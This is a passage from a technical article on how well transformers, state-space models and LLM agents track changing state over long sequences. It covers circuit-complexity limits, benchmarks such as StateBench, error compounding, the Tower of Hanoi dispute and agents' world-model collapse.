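William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal wrote *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* to find out whether a different kind of network escapes the limit. State-space models such as Mamba carry an internal state from one item of the text to the next, which sounds much more like a blindfold player. Each layer updates the state by

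$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the new item, $h_i$ is the state after it, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. Because the update is linear, a computer does not have to carry out the steps in order. It can write the final state as a sum, in which the contribution of each item is multiplied by all the $A$ matrices that come after it.

The power of the network depends on how hard these products are to compute. In an early model called S4, every $A$ is the same matrix. In Mamba, each $A$ is diagonal, so it only multiplies each number in the state by another number. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product. These models are therefore in TC⁰ as well, and if the conjecture holds, they can't solve the five-object task at every length either. The proof no longer works if each item can have its own arbitrary matrix. A matrix can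 then represent a swap, and a single layer of this kind can solve the task. An ordinary recurrent neural network (RNN), which applies a nonlinear function at every step, can solve it too, but it has to take the items in order, which makes it harder to run on parallel hardware.

They also proved that following a chess game in coordinate notation is at least as hard as following the five objects. Their board has a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. For every swap of two of these pieces there is a series of legal moves with the same effect. The following moves swap the pieces on a8 and c8:

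a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1

White only moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Black's piece on a8 travels through a7 and c7 to c8, and the one on c8 travels through c6 and a6 to a8. A rook and a queen can both make all these moves, so the text of the moves is the same whichever piece is on which square. A player has to solve the five-object task to say whether the rook is on a8 after a long series of such swaps.

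This proof wouldn't work with standard chess notation, which names the moving piece, because the last move to a8 would reveal the answer. The proof also ignores the rule that a repeated position can end the game in a draw, and real games rarely resemble the sequences it uses. A network that fails on the hardest possible sequences may still follow ordinary games. Ordinary games are also short, and combining 80 half-moves would take only seven rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao rebuilt so few positions in ChessArena, especially since both could write out their reasoning.

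### What networks learn to do in one pass

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained small networks to test the theory. They used three tasks with 60 possible states each. The first was the five-object task, restricted to rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. In the second, order also matters, but the rearrangements do break down into stages of counting. The third was addition on a clock with 60 hours. The networks had to give the correct state after every item, and the researchers recorded how many layers each type of network needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on sequences of a given length.

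RNNs and the state-space model with freely chosen matrices needed one layer, however long the sequence. In both tasks where order matters, transformers, Mamba and S4 needed more layers as sequences grew longer, and transformers needed at least as many as the other two. The theory predicts this for the five objects but not for the other task, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Either these networks are weaker than such circuits, or a solution with few layers exists and training fails to find it.

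Transformers trained on permutations do seem to learn to combine neighbours. Belinda Li and colleagues examined the inner workings of such transformers in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) and described two procedures. One combines neighbouring rearrangements in rounds, much as in the example with the helpers. The other first works out the parity of the result, meaning whether an odd or an even number of swaps would produce it. Finding the parity is the light-switch problem again, so it takes only a fixed number of layers. In the four-swap example, the parity is even, which rules out 60 of the 120 orders. The network then finds the right one of the other 60 by combining neighbours.

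Li and colleagues used a technique called patching to tell the two procedures apart. The experimenter changes the input, copies part of the network's internal activity from the original run into the new one, and measures how far this restores the original answer. If the network handles parity separately, copying some parts should restore only half of the accuracy, while copying others should restore all of it. Such a network can get the parity right but the order wrong, in which case it would do better than chance without tracking where any particular object is.

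Earlier research had looked for board positions inside networks trained on board games. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity, and these could tell what stood on nearly every square. Changing the network's internal representation of the board also changed which moves it predicted. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found that probes also worked on a network trained on the moves of chess games. Many people took such results as evidence that language models build an internal picture of the world.

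Later evidence suggests these pictures can be wrong in places. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that could not exist, and it often failed when the researchers forced it to take detours. In chess, high accuracy on single squares can hide similar errors, but the all-or-nothing measure that Walker and Lyons use would expose them.

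### Recurrent networks that can swap

Since 2024, researchers have designed recurrent networks that are easy to train in parallel and can still represent a swap. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, keeps its memory in a matrix $S$ and updates it by

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $k_t$ is a vector of length 1 that works as an address, and $v_t$ is the new content for that address. The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the network overwrites. When $\beta_t$ is 1, the term in brackets erases the old content at that address, and the last term writes the new content there. This works well for updating a fact, but not for swapping two values.

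In 2025 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proposed letting $\beta_t$ go up to 2. The term in brackets can then reverse the memory along the address instead of erasing it. Take a memory with two places, let $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ point along the difference between them, and set $\beta$ to 2:

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the contents of the two places. With the wider range for $\beta$, a network of this type can in theory solve any tracking problem with a finite number of states, including the five-object task.

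*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests how much of this networks actually learn. Its benchmark, StateBench, describes changes to a few variables and asks for their final values. It has four levels of difficulty. At the first, a variable keeps its first value. At the second, a new value can replace the old one. At the third, the new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5, and at the fourth, variables can also swap values. The networks had 275 million parameters and were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested on up to 64,000.

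Transformers learned the first two levels at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy fell on longer sequences, immediately for some versions and at about ten times the training length for others. They did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet was perfect on the first three levels at every length, and on swaps at the training lengths. On longer swap sequences, its accuracy held up to roughly ten times the training lengths with the longer range for $\beta$, but fell immediately with the shorter range. Its success at the third level with the shorter range was surprising because earlier theory had seemed to rule it out. The researchers proved that rounding inside the network can make some problems of this kind solvable.

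These advantages mostly disappeared in networks trained on ordinary text. Olmo 3 (a 7-billion-parameter transformer) and a hybrid version that mixes attention with Gated DeltaNet layers both got about 90 per cent right when new values replaced old ones, but both were at chance on swaps at every length. Models also did worse on the same sequence when it described cells in a spreadsheet. So a suitable design makes it possible for a network to learn to track swaps, but general training doesn't seem to teach it.

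Some ordinary code, not only puzzles, seems to need the harder kind of tracking, in which new values don't simply replace old ones. The researchers counted the steps of a program at which a changed value could affect the result. The first two levels of StateBench have few such steps, because later values wipe out earlier ones, and the other two have many. Short Python functions from a test called CRUXEval fell into both groups, with peaks at very low and very high counts.

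### Why writing the steps down helps

All the limits so far apply to one pass through the network. A language model makes a new pass for each token it writes, with the previous tokens added to its input. Every pass has the same fixed depth, but each can build on the one before, so a model that writes more also gets more steps in a row. It can then use the simplest method, writing down the new order after every swap. To produce the next line, it has to find the last order it wrote and apply the next swap in the list to it, so no single pass has to combine a long series of swaps.

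This takes about one written line per swap, or 5,000 letters for 1,000 swaps. A model can write somewhat less by handling several swaps per line, but a few notes are not enough. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) relies on a lemma that a transformer with a sufficiently short scratchpad is still in TC⁰. For example, if the scratchpad grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, there are so few possible scratchpads that a circuit of fixed depth can check all of them at once and pick the one in which every token follows correctly from the earlier ones.

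The same work also considers a program that calls a model repeatedly to decide whether a set of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. The program does all the tracking by keeping a list of the points it has reached, and it calls the model only to check whether a particular link exists. With $N$ points, it needs at most $N^2$ calls and memory proportional to $N$. A transformer with a short scratchpad could not solve the task at every size, unless another widely believed conjecture is false.

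Even models that can write out their reasoning fail at long lists of assignments. StateBench tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna could write down the variables' final values. All four did well when variables kept their values or received new ones. When new values depended on old ones or variables swapped values, their accuracy fell to chance at some point between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. The limit on a single pass can't be the whole explanation, since a careful scratchpad would avoid it. But a record of every variable after every assignment would probably be longer than the input, and a single mistake could make the answer wrong. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its updates right would complete 5,000 of them without a mistake less than 1 per cent of the time.

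### Wrong commands and wrong updates

A model can get a scratchpad step wrong by applying a swap incorrectly or by picking the wrong swap. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) presents a way to separate these errors. A code world model is a language model that has learned to simulate programs by training on records of Python programs running. Each record gives every line as the computer executes it, followed by the values of all the variables. To predict what a program will return, the model writes the same kind of record, alternating between the next command and the resulting state.

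Rahmani gave such a model, CWM, the five-object task as Python programs in which each line reassigns all the variables at once. With three variables, the line "a, b, c = b, c, a" gives a the old value of b, b the old value of c, and c the old value of a. The programs had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 lines of this kind, and an answer counted only if the entire final state was correct. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. GPT-5 also did worse on the same programs as they grew longer.

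CWM usually went wrong by writing the wrong line of the program. In one example, the variables a, b and c held 6, 8 and 6, and the next line was "a, b, c = b, a, c", which should have given 8, 6 and 6. CWM wrote "a, b, c = c, a, b" instead and correctly worked out that this gives 6, 6 and 8. After that, even perfect updates would usually lead to the wrong final state.

Rahmani then repeated the test with teacher forcing, inserting the correct command at every step so that CWM only had to write the new values. Accuracy at 128 lines rose to 90 per cent, or about one wrong update in 1,200 if errors are independent. The updates were as difficult as before, so the collapse in the first test must have come mostly from wrong commands.

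The whole program was in CWM's context, so the model only needed to copy each command from the next line. But the lines looked very much alike, and it seems to have lost track of which came next. It then updated the state correctly for the wrong command, much as a blindfold player who mishears a move correctly updates the position for a move that was never played.

Rahmani concludes that transformers can track state faithfully for hundreds of steps when given the right actions, but the longest test had only 128 steps. GPT-5 was not tested with correct commands, so it may have failed for other reasons.

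CWM's success with correct commands also depends on writing the complete state after every line. Each update needs only the latest values and one command, so the model never has to combine commands. Rahmani cites work by Julien Siems and colleagues in which the records give the state less often, and transformers lose track sooner than linear recurrent networks do. Complete records are long, however, and with a limit of 8,000 tokens, CWM ran out of space on 4.1 per cent of the programs in HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems.

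Wrong updates matter more when a single update is difficult. Rahmani had CWM work out nested operations on different kinds of data. At a depth of five operations, it made no mistakes on numbers, lists or any other type except text. On text, its accuracy was 75 per cent for two operations and 25 per cent for five. Given a single text operation, the model was right 95.3 per cent of the time, so its accuracy after five would have been 79 per cent if the errors were independent.

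Rahmani blames the way language models divide text into tokens. The separator "-." is one token when it stands alone, but "a-.-.b" is split into tokens that don't include it, so the model may fail to find the separator there. File names and paths are also text, so an agent working out a new path may make this kind of mistake even in a short task.

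## Executing a known plan for hundreds of steps

A model can fail a long task by choosing the wrong steps or by carrying out the right steps badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies execution by itself, using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each later message contains one or more of these words, and the model must add their numbers to a running total.

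In one example, the dictionary gives "alarm" a value of 88 and "coach" a value of −31, so the total after the first message is 57. The next message contains "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which brings the total down to −39. The dictionary stays in the context, and the words in each message determine the next step. The latest total is the whole state, so a model that has it right could continue without any of the earlier words.

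In the first experiment, each message contained one word and the models had to answer without written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues tested four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest got the first total right almost every time, but larger models went longer before making a mistake. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake within 15 messages in more than half of its runs.

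The models could look up a word or add two numbers almost perfectly when they had no total to keep. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of completing $H$ steps is then $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for $H$ gives the horizon:

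$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

A model whose accuracy per step improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. The table also shows how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them reliably. A model that gets through 693 steps half the time can manage only about 10 if it has to succeed 99 times in 100.

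The running-sum results don't fit the formula's assumptions. At a constant 99 per cent, Qwen3-32B would have lasted about 69 messages. It fell below half within 15, so its average accuracy per message was at most about 95.5 per cent, even though it started out nearly perfect. Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each turn separately, counting an answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. This accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so the models were getting worse at updating, not just carrying old mistakes forward.

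### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with others in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at message 100.

Even when their history contained no errors, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at message 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in the history, the less accurate the models became, an effect they call self-conditioning.

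Larger models coped better with length but still showed self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at message 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, which teaches language models to continue a text in a way that fits what came before. Larger models are better at this. The skill helps when the prompt contains good examples, but after a long series of wrong totals it makes another wrong total more likely.

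Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy at message 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they presumably added up the numbers again from the beginning, as a blindfold master who has lost the position replays the game. This agrees with Mouseli and Moayedi's finding that reasoning helped mainly by letting the model work out the state again.

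Other remedies worked less well. When Gemma 3 models were told to write out their steps, their earlier mistakes still made new ones more likely. Telling them to check the previous total first helped for a while, but the checks filled the context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check itself. Deleting all but the most recent messages helped, but that is safe only in a task like this one, where the latest total contains everything the model needs.

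Something similar may happen to agents in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating a mistake. But because they had not planted the errors, they could not show that the first mistake caused the later ones. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it does not know what else to do.

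### How many steps fit in one answer

Sinha and colleagues then put all the words into a single message and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. The reasoning models of 2025 got much further:

| Model | Steps in one answer | Implied errors per step |
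|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the horizon formula with $s = 0.8$, so it holds only if errors are independent and equally likely at every step. On that assumption, GPT-5 was right on 99.99 per cent of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.8 per cent, a tiny difference on a single step. Sinha and colleagues ran each of these models only 20 to 50 times per test because of cost, so the gap between Claude and Grok means little, but the gap between GPT-5 and the rest is too large to be due to chance.

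Addition allows a shortcut because order does not matter, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with multiplication of 2-by-2 matrices (tables of numbers), where order does matter. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models again got much further with it.

Newer models still have trouble with long sequences, although the 2026 tests don't separate execution from planning. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents up to three hours for each command-line task. Even the strongest models struggled, and several made substantial progress on hard tasks without finishing them. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On chains of 13 events, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short chains. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding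 agent.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The running-sum experiment was partly a response to an argument about the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

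In Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had models write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They ran 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, was nearly perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at around eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to almost zero. Accuracy also collapsed at some size in three other puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which this happened, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have basic limits in exact computation and do not learn methods that generalise.

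Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, that the experiment had measured how much models can or will write. In someone else's replication, models had stopped listing moves and remarked that the pattern continues. But at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before that. Stopping early could explain some of the failures but not wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with ten disks Claude's first error often came at around move 100.

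*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such an error from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on a seven-disk puzzle. After 22 moves that the benchmark counts as correct, the model put disk 5 on a peg that already held disk 3. It then output 40 more moves and, at move 63, a statement that all the disks had arrived. Moving seven disks takes at least 127 moves, while moving six takes at least 63.

Lawsen is right to object to another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under a rule about who may be left with whom. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues also set puzzles with six or more pairs and counted them as failures. We can't learn anything about the models from those results. However, Claude also failed with three pairs, which can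 be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all of their programs worked, though there were few trials. So the models knew the method. But the computer running the program does all the tracking, and the model never has to carry out the 32,767 moves. Sinha and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models had the right plan and failed to execute it. This would also explain why including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference, since the models already knew it.

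### Why the collapse looks so sudden

The drop in success looks sudden partly because difficulty is measured in disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each extra disk doubles the length of the shortest solution. A model that makes one mistake in every 183 moves, whatever the size of the puzzle, would solve five disks 84 per cent of the time, seven disks 50 per cent, nine disks 6 per cent and ten disks less than 1 per cent. Its accuracy on each move stays the same, but on a chart these results would look like a collapse at eight or nine disks.

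Real models seem to fall off even more steeply. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that a constant, independent error rate fits their data poorly. They assume instead that small inaccuracies in attention build up along the text, and that the model goes wrong only when their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, one for the amount of noise ($r$) and one for roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. If there are two of these, the chance of a fully correct answer of length $c$ is

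$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50 per cent at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

A model of the second kind looks almost flawless on short tasks, so a 25-step test would give a developer little warning of what happens at 100 steps.

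Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a rule for which disk to move next and labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, as Shojaee and colleagues had found, and it followed the predicted curve. A good fit with two adjustable parameters does not prove that noise in attention is the cause. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, although it did once the prompt made the model use the same method for numbers of every length.

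Some steps can also be much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy and the current position and asked for one move and the resulting position. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini erred at most 8 per cent of the time on any step. A program can therefore get models through long versions of the puzzle by passing the state from one call to the next and taking a vote at each step.

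That did not work for Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of coloured pieces have to change places. At low reasoning effort, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most steps right almost every time, but in the larger puzzles they failed more than half the time on a few steps. When they failed, they had usually chosen the right move but written the new position wrongly. In a long row of identical pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 to add one. A vote didn't help because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would help here too.

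Average accuracy can be misleading when one step is much harder than the rest. With 15 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 255 moves. A model might be certain to get the first 254 right but have a 10 per cent chance of getting the last one right. Its average accuracy would be 99.6 per cent, and the horizon formula would give it about a 41 per cent chance of finishing, when its real chance is 10 per cent.

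Shojaee and colleagues found a real failure, but the models mostly failed to carry out a method they knew, rather than lacking one. Some of the results remain unexplained. With 12 disks, Claude made its first error before move 50, earlier than with ten. If mistakes depended only on how many moves it had made, the number of disks should have made no difference. A build-up of small errors also doesn't explain why models wrote less reasoning when the puzzles got harder.

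### Starting from the middle

The state of a long task usually gets more complicated as the task goes on, so a model may fail because there are too many steps or because the state has become too complicated to track. Chenghao Yang and Allyson Ettinger tested this on ChatGPT in 2023, in an experiment that Yang (2026) describes in detail in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. The experiment uses ten boxes and ten keys. Each step opens one box and takes one key, and at the end the model has to list whether each box is open and whether each key has been taken. The prompt first shows the correct list after each of two or five example steps.

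In a second version, Yang and Ettinger left out some early steps and started the model from the state those steps would have produced. This should not have helped if the complicated state were the problem. They also ran both versions with random strings in place of words such as "opened", so that the model could not copy from the description of the step. The table shows how often the model got the whole list right.

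| Prompt | All steps | Early steps skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words, 2 examples | 22% | 46% |
| Random strings, 2 examples | 19% | 48% |
| Ordinary words, 5 examples | 36% | 60% |
| Random strings, 5 examples | 52% | 54% |

Skipping steps roughly doubled the score with two examples. Three of the four conditions support the idea that the number of steps lowered the scores. The last row doesn't, because each figure comes from 50 trials and the difference there amounts to a single trial. Skipping steps also shortens the text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the context's length. Sinha and colleagues later separated the two by correcting the history.

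The model got at least 92 per cent of the individual facts right in every condition in the table. At 92 per cent accuracy, it would get all 20 facts right only about 19 per cent of the time if errors were independent, which is close to the lowest scores. As the steps went on, a growing share of the mistakes concerned boxes and keys that the latest step had not touched. The model either repeated an earlier error or changed a correct fact that the step did not affect. In blindfold chess, this would be like hearing a knight move and then misplacing a rook on the other side of the board.

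## Simulated worlds where the agent's beliefs are checked at every step

In most of the experiments so far, the model was given each step and only had to work out its effect. An agent also chooses its steps, so when it tries something impossible, it may have the state of the world wrong or it may have chosen badly. Researchers can tell these errors apart if the agent writes down what it believes the state is after every step and a program compares this with the true state.

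In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) checked agents' beliefs at every step in small simulated worlds. They report that an agent's picture of the world usually fails before its actions do, and that the failure comes suddenly once there is slightly too much to keep track of.

### Three simulators and a written record

In the first world, GraphNav, the agent finds its way through rooms and doors, and some doors need a key or a switch to open. In ToolDAG, it calls a series of software tools, each of which needs the results of earlier calls. In StatefulPuzzle, it moves objects between rooms and containers to complete a chain of subgoals. All three simulators are deterministic, and after every step they return the true state and whether the action was possible.

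Song and Cai varied the difficulty in two ways. They changed the number of things to keep track of, which in StatefulPuzzle is the total number of rooms, containers and items, here called units. They also changed how strongly the facts depend on one another, which they measured by the number of preconditions for each subgoal.

The agent kept its state outside the model, in a written record that it updated itself, and made three calls to the same model at every step. In the first call, the planner proposed an action based on the record. In the second, after the simulator carried out the action, the updater read the new observation and rewrote the whole record, adding what had become true and removing what was no longer true. The third call judged whether the action was valid, but its verdict did not affect the run.

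### From every puzzle to none

The main experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, in StatefulPuzzle. The agent had 100 runs in each of 16 settings, with at most 40 steps per run. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Units | Made up of | Subgoals | 1 precondition | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 rooms, 1 container, 2 items | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
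| 10 | 3 rooms, 3 containers, 4 items | 3 | 100 | 100 | 72 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 rooms, 6 containers, 9 items | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 rooms, 12 containers, 20 items | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of units mattered more than the number of preconditions. With 5 units, Haiku always met 12 preconditions (six for each of two subgoals), but with 20 units it never met even four. The number of preconditions made a difference only with 10 units.

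Song and Cai then looked more closely at puzzles with one precondition per subgoal. Haiku solved all of those with up to 12 units, 78 per cent of those with 13 and 52 per cent of those with 14. It solved 1 of 78 with 15 units and did hardly any better with more.

### How sudden is the fall?

The main test for an abrupt transition was a drop of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings. But neighbouring settings on the main grid differ by a factor of two, so even a fairly gradual decline could count as abrupt.

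As with the Tower of Hanoi, the compounding of small errors could also produce a steep fall. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of completing 40 steps without an error. At 95 per cent accuracy the chance is 13 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 1.5 per cent. If Haiku's accuracy per step had slipped from 99.9 per cent with 10 units to 90 per cent with 20, its success rate over 40 steps would have dropped from 96 per cent to 1.5 per cent without any critical point.

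The results from the closer look at 10 to 20 units are harder to explain this way. If every run took 40 steps and a single error ruined it, Haiku's accuracy per step would have been 98.4 per cent with 14 units and 89.7 per cent with 15. One extra unit would have made errors six times as common. Raju and Netrapalli's accumulating-noise formula fits the drop only if the extra unit made the task more than seven times as long.

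Something seems to change between 14 and 15 units, but the cause may be the puzzle rather than the model. Puzzles with 10 units have three subgoals and those with 20 have four, so the fourth must be added somewhere between those sizes. The 40-step limit could also make a gradual change look sudden, because an agent that needs 38 steps succeeds and one that needs 42 fails. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solved 46 per cent of the puzzles with 20 units and one precondition, so 40 steps can be enough. But Song and Cai varied the limit only in puzzles with 10 units.

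Haiku did worse in that test even though it was allowed more steps. With 10 units, six preconditions and a limit of 40 steps, it had succeeded in 20 of 100 runs on the main grid. With limits of 42, 48 and 55 steps, it succeeded in only 7 of 147. A higher limit should not make a puzzle harder, and the difference is too large to be chance, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs.

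Song and Cai also chose StatefulPuzzle partly because it showed steep drops. They ran a pilot in all three worlds with two models and ten runs at each level of dependency. They had decided beforehand to use the world in which success fell steadily for both models, in a similar way, and by at least 20 points between some pair of levels. GraphNav and ToolDAG didn't meet these criteria. Fixing the rule in advance is good practice, and the pilot varied the preconditions, whereas the sharpest fall later came from varying the number of units. Even so, we can learn little from the results about worlds in which success doesn't follow this pattern.

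In a follow-up covering more tasks, Song and Cai (2026, *World Model Science*) found that agents' errors cluster in time rather than occurring independently, so the calculations above are only rough. When Song and Cai deliberately added pressure in the same puzzle, collapse again became much more likely. But pressure that arose naturally in a simulated retail service predicted later failure only modestly, which suggests that sudden collapse may be less typical of ordinary tasks.

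The evidence on whether agents recover from mistakes is mixed. The follow-up found that agents doing simulated household tasks were not strongly trapped in false beliefs and could recover from them. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents for production decisions, reports that the first error tends to come early and that accuracy per step never recovers.

### One run, step by step

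To find out what failed first, Song and Cai scored the written record at every step. The score $R_t$ is the number of facts that appear in both the record and the true state, divided by the number that appear in either. The record fails at the first step at which the average score over the latest five steps is below one half:

$$\tau_W = \min\left\{t : \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=0}^{4} R_{t-j} < \frac{1}{2}\right\}$$

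The other moment, $\tau_A$, is the first step at which the agent tries something that is impossible in the true state.

In an invented run with 10 units, the state consists of eight facts: which room the agent is in, where each of the four items is, and whether each of the three containers is open. A wrong fact counts twice against the record, because the true fact is missing and a false one is in its place, so one wrong fact gives a score of 7/9, or 0.78. The record is perfect up to step 19.

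| Step | Action | New error in the record | Score | Five-step average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Put the key in the box | Key still in hand | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 21 | Close the box | Box still open | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 22 | Go to the hall | Rope has moved to the hall | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 23 | Take the lamp | Coin taken as well | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 24 | Open the chest | Chest still closed | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 25 | Go to the study | None | 0.23 | 0.37 |

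The agent's record goes wrong at step 24. At step 26 the agent tries to use the key on a cupboard in the study, which is impossible because the key is in a closed box in another room.

Song and Cai found that the record failed before the first invalid action in most of the collapsed runs they compared, with a median lead of two steps. They found no runs with the opposite order. Their definitions make this result harder to get, because the five-step average delays when the record counts as failed, while a single invalid action counts at once.

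Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that the record and the actions would fail together, and they made this one of two conditions for confirming their account. The results did not meet this condition, and the researchers looked at the order of failure only afterwards. That order would be worth testing again in a study designed for the purpose.

### What the order shows about the cause

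In the invented run, the agent fails because it has been wrong about the key since step 20. The other four errors help push the average below one half but have nothing to do with the invalid action. If the key had been the only mistake, the score would have stayed at 0.78. The agent would still have tried to use the key, but its record would never have failed by Song and Cai's definition. To connect the two failures, a researcher would have to check whether the record was wrong about the fact that made the action impossible.

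An agent can also score low without holding a false belief. A record with three of the eight facts, all correct, scores 0.38, but the agent can still act well if it needs only those three.

The same model writes the record and chooses the actions, so a puzzle that is too hard for it may cause errors in both. The record would then tend to fail first because the updater can get many facts wrong at each step, while the planner chooses only one action. Song and Cai's explanation, that the agent acts on false beliefs about the world, is more plausible for many of the runs, but the order of events alone can't establish it.

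Song and Cai did not directly test whether the invalid actions stop when the agent's record is replaced with the true state. Mouseli and Moayedi ran a similar test in their file system and found that an accurate table did not reproduce the benefit of written reasoning, so a correct record is not always enough.

Song and Cai's results show that agents can lose track of the world even when they keep a written record of its state. All their agents kept this record in the same structured form, so we can't tell whether it helped or whether rereading the history would have worked better. Rewriting the whole record at every step may even have done harm. In Yang and Ettinger's experiment with boxes and keys, ChatGPT sometimes changed correct facts that the latest step had not affected. More units mean more such facts to copy at each step, which might explain why the number of units mattered so much.

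### Maps that get worse while nothing moves

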